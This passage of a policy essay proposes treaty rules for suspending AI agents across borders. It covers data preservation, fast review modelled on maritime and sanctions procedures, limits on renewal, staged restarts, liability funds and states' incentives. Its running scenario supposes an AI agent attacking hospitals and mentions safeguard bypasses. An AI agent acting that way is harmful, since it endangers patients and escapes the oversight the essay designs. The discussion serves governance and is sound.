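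A developer can also lose its lead over competitors, depending on what the order stops. If it must withdraw a model from users, it loses revenue, but its researchers can still build the next one. If it must halt a training run, it loses time that no later ruling can restore. For a developer 90 days ahead of a rival that keeps working, a 19-day halt in training uses up about a fifth of the lead, and a 90-day halt uses up all of it.

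Lost data is the easiest of these harms to prevent. None of the forty instruments that Perez surveyed gives a complete account of what operators must preserve or when a system may resume, so a treaty would have to specify both. It should cover at least four things:

- **Model weights.** The operator should keep an encrypted copy that no single person can open, since the weights of a suspended model are also worth stealing.
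- **Training checkpoints.** These are saved copies of an unfinished model. If the operator cuts the power without saving one, it loses all the work since the last.
- **Logs.** Anthropic keeps customer data from Fable for 30 days. Under a rule like that, the first records of an incident could disappear in the fifth week of a suspension, so the order should stop routine deletion.
- **Users' files.** Customers should be able to download their own work even while the agent is off.

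The duty should also bind cloud companies, because they often delete a rented machine when the customer stops paying, and a suspended company may soon stop paying. The preserved logs may contain medical records or trade secrets, so the order should name who may read them and when the operator must delete them.

### A first hearing within days

In June, Anthropic had to argue its case to the department that had issued the order. It could have sued, but thezvi argues that a lawsuit would mostly have ended the chance of a political settlement. A company that depends on a government's goodwill may therefore not challenge even a weak order. A treaty can avoid this by making review automatic. The review should also continue after the system is restored. Otherwise, a state that expects to lose can avoid a ruling by lifting the order first.

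Rasser proposes a similar procedure for American law. A statutory agency would conduct an emergency review within 72 hours and could then order temporary measures. Independent validation and a written determination would have to follow within 30 days. The government would carry the burden of proof, and an order would lapse if the agency missed its deadlines.

Seventy-two hours is very short for assessing a new model, as Rasser accepts. But the reviewers would be checking only one claim, and they would already have results from pre-release tests. A neutral laboratory could have tested the central dispute about Fable this way, by giving the same code and prompts to Fable and several older models and comparing their outputs.

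The operator also needs to know what it is accused of. Within 24 hours, it should receive a written summary that identifies the machines, the times and the conduct, even if the underlying intelligence stays secret. Its engineers cannot work out what to fix if the summary cites only "a national security threat".

International law already has two review procedures with useful rules, one for detained ships and the other for people under sanctions.

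Under the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a coastal state that detains a foreign ship for illegal fishing or pollution must in many cases release it promptly once the owner posts a reasonable bond (money held as security). If the state does not, Article 292 lets the ship's flag state take the question of release to a court. The two states have ten days from the detention to agree on a court. If they fail, the flag state can usually go to the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea, which rules only on release and leaves the alleged offence to the domestic courts.

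The tribunal's rules require a hearing within 15 days of the application, normally with one day for each side, and a judgment within 14 days of the hearing's end. In its first case, in 1997, the tribunal took three weeks to order Guinea to release a tanker, the *Saiga*, but Guinea kept the ship for almost three more months. If the tribunal's deadlines had applied to Fable, the judgment could have come as late as 22 July, three weeks after the model returned.

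A bond suits a ship better than an AI agent. It secures payment of a fine if the owner never returns to court, but it does not stop an agent from attacking another hospital. In the *Volga* case of 2002, the tribunal also held that the bond for a Russian fishing vessel could not include two conditions Australia wanted, a tracking system on the vessel and a further million Australian dollars from its owner as a guarantee of good behaviour. A new safeguard like Fable's classifier would be a technical condition, as the tracking system was, so an AI clause should allow such conditions while copying the tribunal's deadlines and narrow question.

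Article 290 is more flexible. It covers provisional measures, which are orders that protect each side's rights until a final decision. The tribunal can issue them when waiting would risk irreparable harm, and can change or revoke them if circumstances change. Under an AI treaty, A could ask for a halt, B could ask for a restart, and either could ask for an order that the other preserve its logs. The orders are binding, but a state may still not comply. In November 2013, the tribunal ordered Russia to release the Greenpeace ship *Arctic Sunrise* in return for a guarantee of €3.6 million. Russia stayed away from the hearing and kept the ship until the following summer.

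The UN Security Council keeps a sanctions list of people and groups linked to ISIL (Islamic State) and Al-Qaida. States must freeze the assets of those listed and stop them from travelling. In 2009, after European courts began striking down measures based on the list, the Council created an Ombudsperson to examine requests to be removed from it.

The Ombudsperson collects information for four months, then spends two months discussing the case with the petitioner and the committee that manages the list. Either period can be extended by up to two months. The Ombudsperson then recommends in a report whether to keep or end the listing, based on whether present evidence still provides a reasonable and credible basis for it.

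The committee has 15 members, the same states as the Security Council, and has 30 days to consider the report. If the Ombudsperson recommends removal, the sanctions end 60 days later unless all 15 members agree to keep them. If they cannot agree, any member can have the question sent to the full Council, which has 60 days to decide. Keeping the sanctions then requires nine votes and no veto. In the office's first decade, the committee never overruled a recommendation for removal.

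| | Prompt release | Provisional measures | Ombudsperson |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may apply | The ship's flag state, or someone acting for it | A state in the dispute | The listed person or group |
| During the review | The ship usually stays in port | The tribunal decides what each side must do | The sanctions stay in force |
| Time | About a month from the application | No fixed limit, but priority over other cases | About nine months, or thirteen with both extensions |
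| Question | Should the ship go free, and for what bond? | Is there an urgent risk of irreparable harm? | Is there still a credible basis for the listing? |
| Effect | Binding | Binding, but open to change | Takes effect unless the committee or the Council overrules it |

The Ombudsperson's timetable would be far too slow for AI, but the voting rule is worth copying. A reviewer could recommend a restart, which would take effect after 48 hours unless the council overruled it. Requiring a unanimous vote to overrule, as the sanctions committee does, would probably be too strict, because on a council of 41 a single ally of B could stop the other 40 members from overruling a bad recommendation. A two-thirds vote, as in the test-ban treaty, would be safer.

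Review by the Ombudsperson depends on one official, and the office stood empty for almost a year from August 2017. An AI treaty would need several reviewers with deputies, and a rule that a suspension expires if nobody is available to hear the case. The Ombudsperson also cannot force a state to hand over secret evidence. A reviewer under an AI clause could at least disregard any evidence that the requesting state refuses to show.

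### How a renewal becomes a ban

An expiry date does little if the same people can renew the order as often as they like. In the United States, a national emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year since.

If a suspension expires after 30 days unless renewed, and the probability of renewal is *r* each time, it lasts 30 / (1 − *r*) days on average. The probability that it is still in force after a year is *r*¹², because it must be renewed 12 times to last that long.

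| Chance of each renewal | Average length | Chance of lasting more than a year |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60 days | 0.02% |
| 90% | 300 days | 28% |
| 97% | 1,000 days | 69% |

In practice, each renewal may make the next more likely. Officials get used to the halt, customers find other suppliers, and nobody wants to be blamed for a restart that goes wrong. The agent also can't produce evidence of good behaviour while it is off, so if B's operator must prove the agent is safe, it may never be able to.

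A should therefore bear the burden of proof for renewal. It should have to show that the danger still exists, either with evidence newer than the last decision or by explaining why the old evidence still holds. The operator could exploit this by withholding its logs until the order expired, so each day it delays supplying them should extend the order by a day.

Each renewal could also need a larger majority. The following wording is a sample and does not come from an actual treaty:

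> A suspension ends after 14 days unless the Council renews it. The first extension of an interim halt requires three-fifths of all members, the second two-thirds and the third three-quarters. No suspension may last more than 45 days.

On a council of 41, the three votes would need 25, 28 and 31 members in favour. After a 72-hour interim halt, a suspension with 27 supporters would pass the first vote and fail the second, so it would end on day 17. With 30 supporters, it would fail the third vote and end on day 31. These rules are much stricter than the 30-day lapse in MIRI's draft.

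A drawback of this design is that, by the third vote, 11 members could end a justified suspension by staying away, and some of them might be sympathetic to the developer. But if an agent is still dangerous after 45 days, there has been time for an ordinary procedure with a full hearing. States that want a permanent ban should have to propose one openly.

At every renewal, A should also have to explain why a milder measure would not be enough. Rasser's proposal matches the measure to the severity of the case. For a narrow bypass, the developer would fix the fault and monitor the model. More serious cases would call for restricted access and fuller logging, and only an acute threat would justify an emergency order. In the hospital case, B might first stop the agent completely, then let it work again without access to outside networks.

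A time limit can also fail if a state replaces the measure it covers with a different one. Russia detained a Japanese fishing vessel, the *Tomimaru*, in 2006, and its courts ordered the ship's confiscation. Japan applied to the tribunal for prompt release in July 2007. Russia's Supreme Court rejected the owner's last challenge later that month, and the tribunal then held that there was no longer a detention to end. B could similarly let the treaty suspension expire and ban the agent under its own safety law the next day. The treaty cannot easily prevent this, since B may regulate machines on its territory. But it could forbid B from calling the ban a treaty obligation, and forbid A from making a second request on the same facts.

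The sanctions list had no such limits when the Security Council added Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman, in October 2001. The Council describes its sanctions as preventive and says they do not depend on criminal standards of proof. Kadi won in the European courts but stayed on the UN list until October 2012, when a review by the Ombudsperson led to his removal.

### Restarting in stages

Supervised testing gives the operator a way to produce the evidence it lacks. Perez describes the return of Fable and Mythos as a sequenced reopening that depended on evidence, though nobody had written the sequence down beforehand. A clause could set one out:

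1. The operator runs the agent on isolated machines, with copies of its tools and no route to the internet. Reviewers repeat the conduct that caused the suspension.
2. A small group of users gets access, and the operator keeps complete logs. The agent has only the permissions it needs for their work.
3. If it passes a fixed period without a similar incident, the remaining users return and the reviewers stop monitoring it.

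The operator should be able to reach the first stage while the suspension is still in force. If the order expires because the council fails to act, the agent could enter the second stage for two weeks before returning fully. This would give hospitals in A some protection after a missed vote without keeping B's company closed because of it.

The conditions for restoring a system should deal with the fault that led to the halt. Those set in June went further. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and report malicious activity, but also to work with the government on standards and releases for "future models", according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic set to restore Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Some of these promises may be sensible, but a company whose main product is offline cannot easily refuse them, and a requesting state could use the same pressure to obtain trade secrets or favourable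 terms for its own firms.

Conditions also need a test that the operator can pass or fail. CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* quotes Lutnick as saying the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5". Another developer could not tell from that what level of safety was enough. Anthropic reports that government testers found both its old and its new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If Anthropic reports their view accurately, it is hard to say which technical result justified either the suspension or the restart.

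If a safeguard blocks exactly 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of getting through at least once. Repeated attempts with the same prompt are probably not independent, and Anthropic says the few that succeed may not reveal enough to help an attacker. But the figure covers only the technique in Amazon's report, so reviewers should also test variations on it. They should agree with the operator beforehand on how many successes would send the system back to the previous stage.

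## Liability for wrongful suspension

Passing the tests brings the agent back online but does not compensate anyone for the time it was off. Suppose an AI service earns $20 million a day and an order halts it for 18 days, about as long as the June 2026 suspension. The operator loses $360 million in revenue, almost four times the OPCW's annual budget, and that excludes its users' losses. If the service was attacking hospitals, the operator has a poor claim to compensation, but none of the AI treaty drafts settles who bears the loss if it was not.

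A suspension can be wrongful in three ways:

- State A breaks the clause, for instance by sending the request from an office that has no right to make one.
- A follows the clause and has reasonable evidence, but the evidence turns out to be wrong, perhaps because somebody forged the logs.
- The agent really is attacking hospitals, but the order shuts down a whole data centre when blocking one account would have been enough.

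Existing treaties treat these cases differently, and the rules for ships are the most developed.

### Compensation at sea

The United Nations Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) has three compensation rules, each covering a different reason for stopping a ship. Under Article 106, a state that seizes a ship on suspicion of piracy "without adequate grounds" is liable to the ship's flag state for any loss or damage. The wording seems to refer to the grounds the state had at the time, so a state that acted on good evidence would probably owe nothing if that evidence later proved false.

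Under Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship may board a foreign vessel on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect piracy, slave trading or a few other things. If the suspicions prove unfounded, even if they were reasonable, Article 110(3) requires that the ship be compensated unless it did something to justify them. The paragraph does not specify who must pay, but it is presumably the warship's state.

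Article 111(8) concerns hot pursuit, in which a coastal state chases a foreign ship out of its waters and arrests it beyond them. The state must have good reason to believe that the ship broke its laws, must signal the ship to stop before the chase begins, and may not interrupt the chase. If it stops a ship outside the territorial sea without meeting these conditions, it must compensate the ship, even if its only mistake was procedural. Unlike Article 110(3), the paragraph has no exception for a ship that behaved suspiciously, so read literally it would let even a smuggler claim compensation.

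An AI clause should not go that far. Suppose A forgets to sign a request to suspend an agent that really is attacking hospitals, and sends a valid request an hour later. Compensation should cover only the hour of business the operator lost because of the faulty request.

The SUA Protocol on boarding ships has been in force since 28 July 2010, according to i-law's *The Ratification of Maritime Conventions*. Article 8bis(10), as the Centre for International Law reproduces it, makes states liable when the grounds for a measure prove unfounded and the ship did nothing to justify it, when a measure was unlawful, or when it went beyond what was reasonably required "in light of available information". States must also provide "effective recourse", meaning a workable way to claim, though the Protocol does not specify a court.

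Under the Protocol, whether a suspension request was excessive depends on what officials could have known at the time, but whether its grounds were sound is judged with hindsight. If a state's officials request a narrow halt on good evidence, the request is not excessive. The state could still owe compensation if that evidence is discredited a week later.

An AI clause could not copy this paragraph unchanged, because it makes states liable only for damage "attributable to them". B's own officials would order the halt, so B might have to pay for A's bad evidence. Under the Protocol, a flag state is not liable merely because it authorised a boarding, but B would be ordering the halt itself. The flag state may also attach conditions about responsibility to its permission, and B could likewise agree to a halt on condition that A covers the losses. However, B would have no chance to set that condition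 if it stayed silent and the timer ran out. The clause should therefore make A responsible for its evidence unless the two states agree otherwise.

The exception for a ship's own conduct also needs adapting. If an agent scanned a hospital's network without permission but never locked a record, its operator could argue that only the software had acted suspiciously, not the company. The clause should therefore treat the agent's conduct as the operator's when deciding compensation. The exception should also apply if the operator switched off logs that would have cleared the agent.

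The Chemical Weapons Convention offers much less. States must refrain from unfounded inspection requests, and after each challenge inspection the Executive Council reviews whether the requesting state abused its right to request one. Both states may take part in that review. If it finds abuse, the council considers whether the requesting state should bear "any of the financial implications" of the inspection. Those words fit the inspectors' travel and laboratory costs better than a factory's lost production. A state that made an honest mistake pays nothing. No state has ever requested a challenge inspection, so the council has not had to apply the rule.

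| Rule | The state broke the rules | Reasonable grounds proved unfounded | The measure was justified but excessive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law of the Sea, Article 106 (piracy) | Compensation if the grounds were inadequate | Apparently none | Not mentioned |
| Law of the Sea, Article 110(3) (boarding) | Not mentioned separately | Compensation, unless the ship's own acts justified the suspicion | Not mentioned |
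| Law of the Sea, Article 111(8) (hot pursuit) | Compensation | Apparently none, if the state had good reason for its belief | Not mentioned |
| SUA Protocol, Article 8bis(10) | Compensation | Compensation, unless the ship's own acts justified the measure | Compensation |
| Chemical Weapons Convention, Article IX | The council considers charging an abusive requester | None | None |

Where a treaty does not mention excess, general international law may still cover it, as Guinea discovered after it arrested the tanker *Saiga*.

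### What the *Saiga* recovered

The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea (ITLOS) ordered the ship's release in 1997 and ruled on the arrest itself on 1 July 1999, 20 months after the arrest took place.

In October 1997 the *Saiga*, a tanker flying the flag of Saint Vincent and the Grenadines, sold fuel to three fishing vessels about 22 nautical miles from a Guinean island. Guinea regarded this as smuggling under a customs law that it applied up to 250 nautical miles from its coast. A patrol boat caught the tanker the next day, south of Guinea's exclusive economic zone, the belt of sea where a coastal state controls fishing and other resources. The officers fired live ammunition at the ship without the required warnings, then fired again on deck, badly injuring two people.

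According to ITLOS's *Summary of the Judgment of 1 July 1999* (1999), the arrest was unlawful for three reasons: Guinea could not apply its customs law that far from its coast, its patrol boats had interrupted the chase, and nobody had signalled the ship to stop before the chase began. Guinea committed a separate violation by using excessive force. The tribunal rejected Guinea's plea of necessity because extending the customs law was not the only way to protect its tax revenue.

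ITLOS's judgment in *Navire « Saiga » (No. 2)* (1999) starts from the 1928 principle that reparation should, as far as possible, wipe out all the consequences of the unlawful act. The tribunal reviewed the invoices and awarded $2,123,357.

| Loss | Award |
|---|---|
| Fuel that Guinea unloaded | $875,256 |
| Lost income from chartering the ship | $650,250 |
| Costs of the detention in port | $256,892 |
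| Damage to the ship, including repairs | $202,764 |
| The captain's detention | $17,750 |
| Detention of others on board, and the two injured people | $120,445 |

Most of these sums earned 6% interest. The tribunal allowed 8% on the fuel to reflect lost profit, and 3% on the awards for detention and suffering.

The tribunal awarded no money for the violation of Saint Vincent's own rights, because it considered its declaration that Guinea had acted wrongfully to be enough. It also refused to compensate Saint Vincent for lost ship-registration fees or the time its officials had spent on the case. The tribunal decided by 13 votes to 7 that each side would pay its own legal costs.

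The *Saiga* left port 80 days after Guinea received the bank guarantee for its release, and the tribunal agreed that this was not prompt. It still found no breach of its release order, because the delay had several causes, not all of them Guinea's fault. Similarly, if B lifts the suspension of an AI system and the cloud company takes another week to restore the machines, the operator could have nobody to claim against for that week. A treaty should assign the cost of each stage of a restart in advance.

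### What an AI operator could claim

The $360 million in the example is lost revenue, but compensation normally covers lost profit. If the halt saved the operator $8 million a day in electricity and rented computing, its net loss would be $12 million a day, or $216 million over the 18 days. At the *Saiga*'s usual rate of 6%, a 20-month wait for judgment would add about $22 million in simple interest. The *Saiga*'s whole award equals roughly two and a half hours of this service's revenue, so a procedure that was adequate for the ship's invoices might not be adequate for the service's.

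Some losses from a suspension are hard to prove. Customers who left during the halt might have left anyway. A training run earns no income while it is under way, so its developer would have to estimate how much it lost by reaching the market, say, three weeks late. Shipping contracts often avoid such arguments with demurrage, an agreed daily payment for delaying a ship. An AI treaty could similarly fix a daily rate, perhaps the service's average daily net income over the previous 90 days, taken from audited accounts. For training runs, the rate could be the cost of renting the idle chips. The operator could not claim more than the fixed rate, but it could be paid within weeks.

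The users' losses may be larger than the operator's, and they are scattered across many countries. In the *Saiga* case, Guinea objected that some of the people who had lost money were not nationals of Saint Vincent. ITLOS replied that a ship, everything on it and everyone with an interest in its operations count as a unit, and that the flag state may claim for all of them. Otherwise each sailor and cargo owner would need their own government to bring a claim. Customers of a cloud service would face much the same problem.

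A data centre has no flag state. B is the nearest equivalent, but it gave the order to halt, so it would have a conflict of interest in proving that the order was wrong. C, where the company has its seat, has a better motive to pursue the claim, though it might drop the case to protect its relations with A. C could also face a procedural obstacle, because a foreign company must ordinarily try the courts of the state that harmed it before its own government can take up the claim. The tribunal did not apply that rule in the *Saiga* case, partly because the people on the ship had no jurisdictional connection with Guinea, whereas a company that rents machines in B does have such a connection with B.

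A workable clause could let the operator claim directly and include its paying customers in the same claim, with a deadline of a few months. The clause would probably have to exclude people who used a free service or dealt only with the operator's customers. Otherwise the requesting state could not estimate its liability before asking for a suspension.

A justified halt can also harm users. If B has to shut down a building to stop the agent, the other tenants lose business through no fault of their own, and none of the three kinds of wrongful suspension covers them. Article 115 of the United Nations convention covers a similar loss. If a ship's crew sacrifices an anchor or a fishing net to avoid damaging an undersea cable, the cable's owner must indemnify the ship's owner, provided that the ship's owner took reasonable precautions beforehand. By that logic, those who benefited from the shutdown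 would compensate the tenants, perhaps after recovering what they could from the company whose agent caused the emergency.

### Who pays, and whom an operator can sue

The simplest way to divide liability is to make each participant pay for its own mistakes. The state requesting a suspension would pay for bad evidence or an improper request. The state carrying it out would pay if its officials shut down more than was requested. An international body would pay if it ordered the wrong suspension despite having accurate evidence.

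B could have a defence if the operator's staff made the mistake. Under Article 139 of the law of the sea convention, a state that sponsors a deep-seabed mining company is not liable for damage the company causes if the state took "all necessary and appropriate measures" to secure compliance. Similarly, B could avoid paying for damage caused by a technician who pulled the wrong cable if it had required proper shutdown procedures.

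The international body is harder to hold liable, because international organisations usually have immunity from national courts. If a duty officer in the secretariat misreads the evidence and halts the $20-million-a-day service, the operator can sue, but a judge will probably have to dismiss the case. For example, UN peacekeepers brought cholera to Haiti in 2010, and the epidemic killed nearly 10,000 people. The UN refused the victims' compensation claims, and in 2016 an American appeals court upheld its immunity.

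Without immunity, any member's courts could freeze the agency's bank account or order it to lift a suspension. But immunity leaves a wronged company with no court to hear its claim. Suing the member governments instead may not help. After the International Tin Council ran out of money in 1985, British courts held that its members were not liable for its debts.

A treaty can make states and international organisations jointly and severally liable, so that a claimant can recover the whole loss from any one of them, which must then pursue the others for their shares. Article 139 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does this for those that act together in breach of their duties on seabed mining. The 1972 convention on damage from space objects adds a sensible requirement that the claimant go to the organisation first and turn to its members only if the organisation fails to pay within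 six months.

State A is also immune, at least in State B's courts, because requesting a suspension is an act of government. The treaty should therefore set up a claims panel to which operators can apply directly, and require the states and the agency to accept its awards in advance. The agency would keep its immunity in all other proceedings.

### What liability does to A's decision

Liability also affects whether anyone asks for a suspension at all. The calculation behind the standard of proof also works for A's own gains and losses. A counts only its own share *s* of the harm *H* that a needed halt would prevent, and the liability *L* that it would owe for a mistaken one. It expects to gain from making the request when the probability *p* of a real emergency is high enough that

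*p* > *L* / (*L* + *sH*)

Suppose *H* = 100 and *L* = 25. If all the threatened hospitals are in A, then *s* = 1 and A will ask for a halt once the probability exceeds 25/125, or 20%. If the agent threatens ten countries equally, A receives only a tenth of the benefit but still risks the whole bill, so its threshold rises to 25/35, or about 71%.

If 25 is also the true cost of a false alarm, the ten countries together would want a halt at any probability above 20%. Between 20% and 71%, each country would want the agent stopped but would prefer that another took the risk of requesting it, so the agent could keep running.

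English courts face a similar problem with urgent injunctions. The applicant must normally promise to cover the other side's losses if the injunction proves unjustified. The courts usually do not require this promise from a public authority that is enforcing the law, partly because the fear of having to pay could discourage it from acting.

### A shared fund and its abuses

A shared fund can bring A's threshold back to the level the ten countries would want. If A pays only the share of the loss that matches its share of the benefit, *L* falls from 25 to 2.5, and the threshold becomes 2.5/12.5, or 20% again. The fund pays the other 22.5, using contributions from the countries that would have gained if the halt had been correct. This works for any value of *s*, because *s* multiplies both A's costs and its benefits and so cancels out.

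A fund also helps the operator, who doesn't have to collect compensation from a poor or hostile government. The oil-spill conventions are one model. A tanker's owner pays first, up to a cap that depends on the size of the ship. A fund then covers further losses up to a higher limit, with money from companies that receive large amounts of oil by sea. An AI fund could collect from governments and from companies that run large data centres.

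The objection is that low-cost requests encourage abuse. A may have a company that competes with the suspended service and would gain customers whether or not the emergency was real. If that gain is worth *G* to A, the threshold drops to (*L* − *G*) / (*L* + *sH*). With *G* = 3 and *s* = 0.1, several ways of dividing the loss compare as follows.

| Who pays for a false alarm costing 25 | A's liability | Threshold if A has no commercial interest | Threshold if A also gains 3 |
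|---|---|---|---|
| A pays everything | 25 | 71% | 63% |
| A pays up to a cap, and the fund pays the rest | 10 | 50% | 35% |
| A pays a tenth, and the fund pays the rest | 2.5 | 20% | None |
| The fund pays everything | 0 | None | None |

"None" means that A would make the request however weak its evidence was. The division that sets the right threshold for an honest state therefore does not deter a self-interested one. The clause's trigger would still screen out some weak requests, but a state that wants a competitor halted will make its evidence look as strong as possible.

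One answer is to charge A the full loss only if it acted in bad faith. This would add only modestly to existing law. O'Brien notes in a commentary on Article 300 of the law of the sea convention that good faith is already a binding rule of conduct, and that a state can be held responsible for breaching it. But bad faith is hard to prove, because few governments write down that they want to hurt a competitor, and A can usually point to some alert that worried its experts.

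Negligence is easier to establish. Reviewers could ask whether A compared the alert with a second source, identified the right machines and passed on the evidence against suspension. They would judge A by what it could have known at the time, as the SUA Protocol does for excessive measures. But if a careful state relied on false evidence, an innocent operator would get no compensation unless the fund paid.

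The two ideas work better together. Suppose A normally pays a tenth, but must pay the full 25 if reviewers find that it acted carelessly or in bad faith. If they catch half of the abusive requests, a state with a commercial interest faces an average liability of 13.75 for a false alarm, and its threshold rises from zero to about 45%. An honest state's threshold stays at 20% as long as the reviewers never blame it wrongly. If they wrongly blame it for one false alarm in ten, its threshold rises to about 32%. Biased or unpredictable reviewers would therefore bring back much of the reluctance the fund was meant to remove.

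Deposits make the penalty easier to collect. Saint Vincent had to provide a $400,000 bank guarantee to get the *Saiga* released, and the tribunal later ordered Guinea to return the guarantee. In an AI treaty, the state requesting the suspension would provide the deposit instead. It should not have to arrange the money during an emergency, when its hospitals may be locked out of their systems. Each state could pay a standing deposit when it joins, in proportion to its UN dues, and lose part of it after a careless request. It would have to top up the deposit before using the clause again, except where lives were at risk.

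The length of the halt can also determine who pays. In the two-stage procedure, a duty officer orders the first 72 hours largely on A's evidence, and a council decides on any extension. Of the $360 million in the example, $60 million falls in those 72 hours. A could pay a tenth of that ($6 million) and the fund the other $54 million. The remaining $300 million would result from a collective decision, so the fund should cover it, unless A had withheld evidence that would have changed the vote.

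Whether a fund could afford this depends mainly on how many of the requests are mistaken. Suppose states obtain 20 suspensions a year, with an average loss of $15 million. If 84% are mistaken, as with the cyber agency's single test, the mistakes cost $252 million a year. If two independent tests reduce that share to 22%, the cost falls to $66 million. The loss from one 18-day halt of a very large service would exceed either total, so the fund would need a limit on each payment. With a limit of $100 million, the operator in the example would recover about 28% of its lost revenue and have to insure itself for the rest.

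A state should lose the benefit of a liability cap on the same terms as a shipowner under the oil-spill rules, who loses it by causing damage intentionally, or recklessly and knowing that damage will probably result. If A knew its evidence was forged, it should owe the full loss and repay whatever the fund has already given the operator.

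## Why states might accept or refuse such a clause

Liability rules limit the cost of a mistake, but a government that joins gives up some control even if nobody ever makes one. It gives outsiders a say over AI systems in its territory without knowing in advance which systems those will be.

The international relations scholars Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal call this kind of loss a sovereignty cost in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000). They describe rules as hard or soft along three dimensions: obligation (how firmly a rule binds a state), precision (how exactly it defines the required conduct) and delegation (how much power states give somebody else to interpret and apply it). A clause with a binding duty to halt, a four-hour timer and an international duty officer is hard on all three.

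A suspension clause can reduce a state's sovereignty to different degrees. The smallest loss is an unwelcome result in one case, such as an AI agent in the state going offline for two days. The state loses more if its ministry no longer has the final say on AI emergencies in general. It loses the most when a rule affects its relations with its own citizens or territory, as when a foreign government asks for a local company to be stopped.

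States accept hard rules when they need to rely on one another's promises, or when bargaining over each case would take too long. Both reasons apply to an attack on hospitals. Soft rules suit problems that governments don't yet understand, because they are easier to revise. Abbott and Snidal add that powerful states have less need of legal protection and more to lose from binding rules, although an agreement often fails without those states.

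Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, applies a similar test to a treaty that would cap the computing power used in training. Finke ranks preserving sovereignty second among four criteria for deciding when to relax such a cap, after accuracy about the risk and before verifiability and precedent. Members are more likely to break a treaty that leaves them too little freedom. This applies fairly strongly to a suspension clause, because B's own officials have to carry out the halt.

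### Four positions

A rough calculation shows why governments would see the same clause differently. Suppose a group of states hosts the machines in a share *x* of cross-border emergencies and is the victim in a share *y*. Each halt causes the host a loss *c* and spares the victim a loss *b*. The group gains from the clause if *yb* is greater than *xc*, or if *b*/*c* is greater than *x*/*y*. The shares below are invented.

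| Group | Hosts the machines | Is the victim | How large *b*/*c* must be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Builds and hosts frontier systems | 60% | 20% | 3 |
| Hosts data centres for others | 25% | 10% | 2.5 |
| Only uses AI | 5% | 40% | 0.125 |
| Fears attack | 10% | 30% | 0.33 |

In the earlier example, a needed halt prevented €1 million of damage and blocking one account cost €10,000. The benefit is 100 times the cost, so every group gains. Even if only one request in ten were justified, the average benefit would still be about ten times the cost. Closing a data centre cost €5 million, five times the damage prevented, so only the states that merely use AI would want a clause that required it. The calculation leaves out pride, secrecy and domestic politics, and many states belong to more than one group. But it suggests that who would join depends more on the scope of the halt than on the voting rules.

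The United States and China are the clearest members of the first group. They would receive most requests, and each would worry that the other was trying to slow its leading companies. In return, they would gain protection for their own hospitals and power grids, and a way to show that an attack by a private company's agent was not an act of state. Christopher LaRoche, quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure, it is unclear how either government would convince the other that the attack was not deliberate. Halting the agent within an hour and handing over the logs would be fairly convincing evidence that it was not.

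States that host data centres for foreign companies have less national pride at stake, since the suspended product would be somebody else's. But they risk losing those companies to a neighbour that hasn't signed. They are also exposed to US export policy. In November 2026 the United States began requiring licences to ship advanced AI chips to Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil, with an exemption for companies based in the US, according to HeadTopics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*. The aim was to stop Chinese firms from using the chips through data centres in third countries. A host that could promise to halt a misused system quickly might have a better case for a licence, though there is no sign that the United States has offered this.

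On 20 November, President Donald Trump said his government would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad (KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026)). If he carried that out, the host state and the developer state would more often be the same country, which is when a host has most reason to resist a suspension request.

A country that only uses AI has almost nothing on its territory for others to suspend, so it gives up little authority by accepting the clause. It could still lose a service its hospitals rely on because of a dispute between two other states. It may also lack the staff to use the clause. At a UN summit in Barbados, a UN official said that high-income countries have about 500 teams able to respond to AI incidents, while low-income countries have six (Mediafax's *Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi*;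 roughly, "Humanity must keep control of its own world"). A ministry without such a team would struggle to identify the machines attacking it. If the clause treats silence as consent after a deadline, the deadline would usually pass before the ministry could answer someone else's request.

States that fear attack want AI systems halted as fast as possible, but a false request is also most dangerous to them. A few hours before invading, an enemy could use one to try to switch off an AI system that helps run their air defences or electricity grid. The clause should therefore stop applying between states at war, and probably also when one state has massed forces on the other's border, although the second condition would be much harder to define.

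These states have also taken the strictest positions on sovereignty in cyberspace. *The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) describes a trade-off between protection from foreign intrusion and freedom to intrude on others. The African Union, whose 55 members have mostly been targets, regards any unauthorised access by one state to infrastructure in another as unlawful. Austria's 2024 position paper, published after a large cyberattack on its foreign ministry, also covers industrial espionage. A clause that let state A remotely shut down machines in state B would authorise what these states want to forbid. A clause under which B's own officials carried out the shutdown would fit their position much better.

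### Why flag states said yes

The boarding agreements are the best evidence that governments will accept a response deadline, since several small states agreed to let silence after that deadline count as consent. Their motives must be partly inferred, but their circumstances were unusual.

Liberia signed in February 2004, six months after a peace agreement ended its civil war, when it badly needed American support. The Marshall Islands relies on the United States for its defence and for much of its budget. Companies in Virginia ran both countries' shipping registries. Panama had already accepted the procedure for drug smuggling, so extending it to weapons was a small step.

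The registries also had a commercial reason to agree. Shipowners can change flags easily, and ships from a registry known for missile smuggling would face delays and inspections in every port. Ordinarily a registry might have refused for fear of losing customers to a laxer competitor, but the largest registries signed within months of each other, which left shipowners with fewer alternatives. The flag states also gave up little sovereignty, because the ships were far from home, few people aboard were their citizens, and they could refuse any request.

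Reciprocity probably played little part in states' decisions to accept the ship-boarding agreements. The agreements give both sides boarding rights, but the US Navy and Coast Guard were far more likely to board a Liberian tanker than Liberia was to board an American ship. States with more power to refuse often did. China and India stayed out of the Proliferation Security Initiative, and China questioned whether such interceptions were legal.

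The prospects for acceptance are encouraging among states that host data centres for others, but much less so for the United States and China. If a group of host states joined on the same day, each might have less fear of losing tenants to the others. The United States would have the most leverage over these states, but it would be asking them to accept a duty that it might not accept itself.

### The case for refusing

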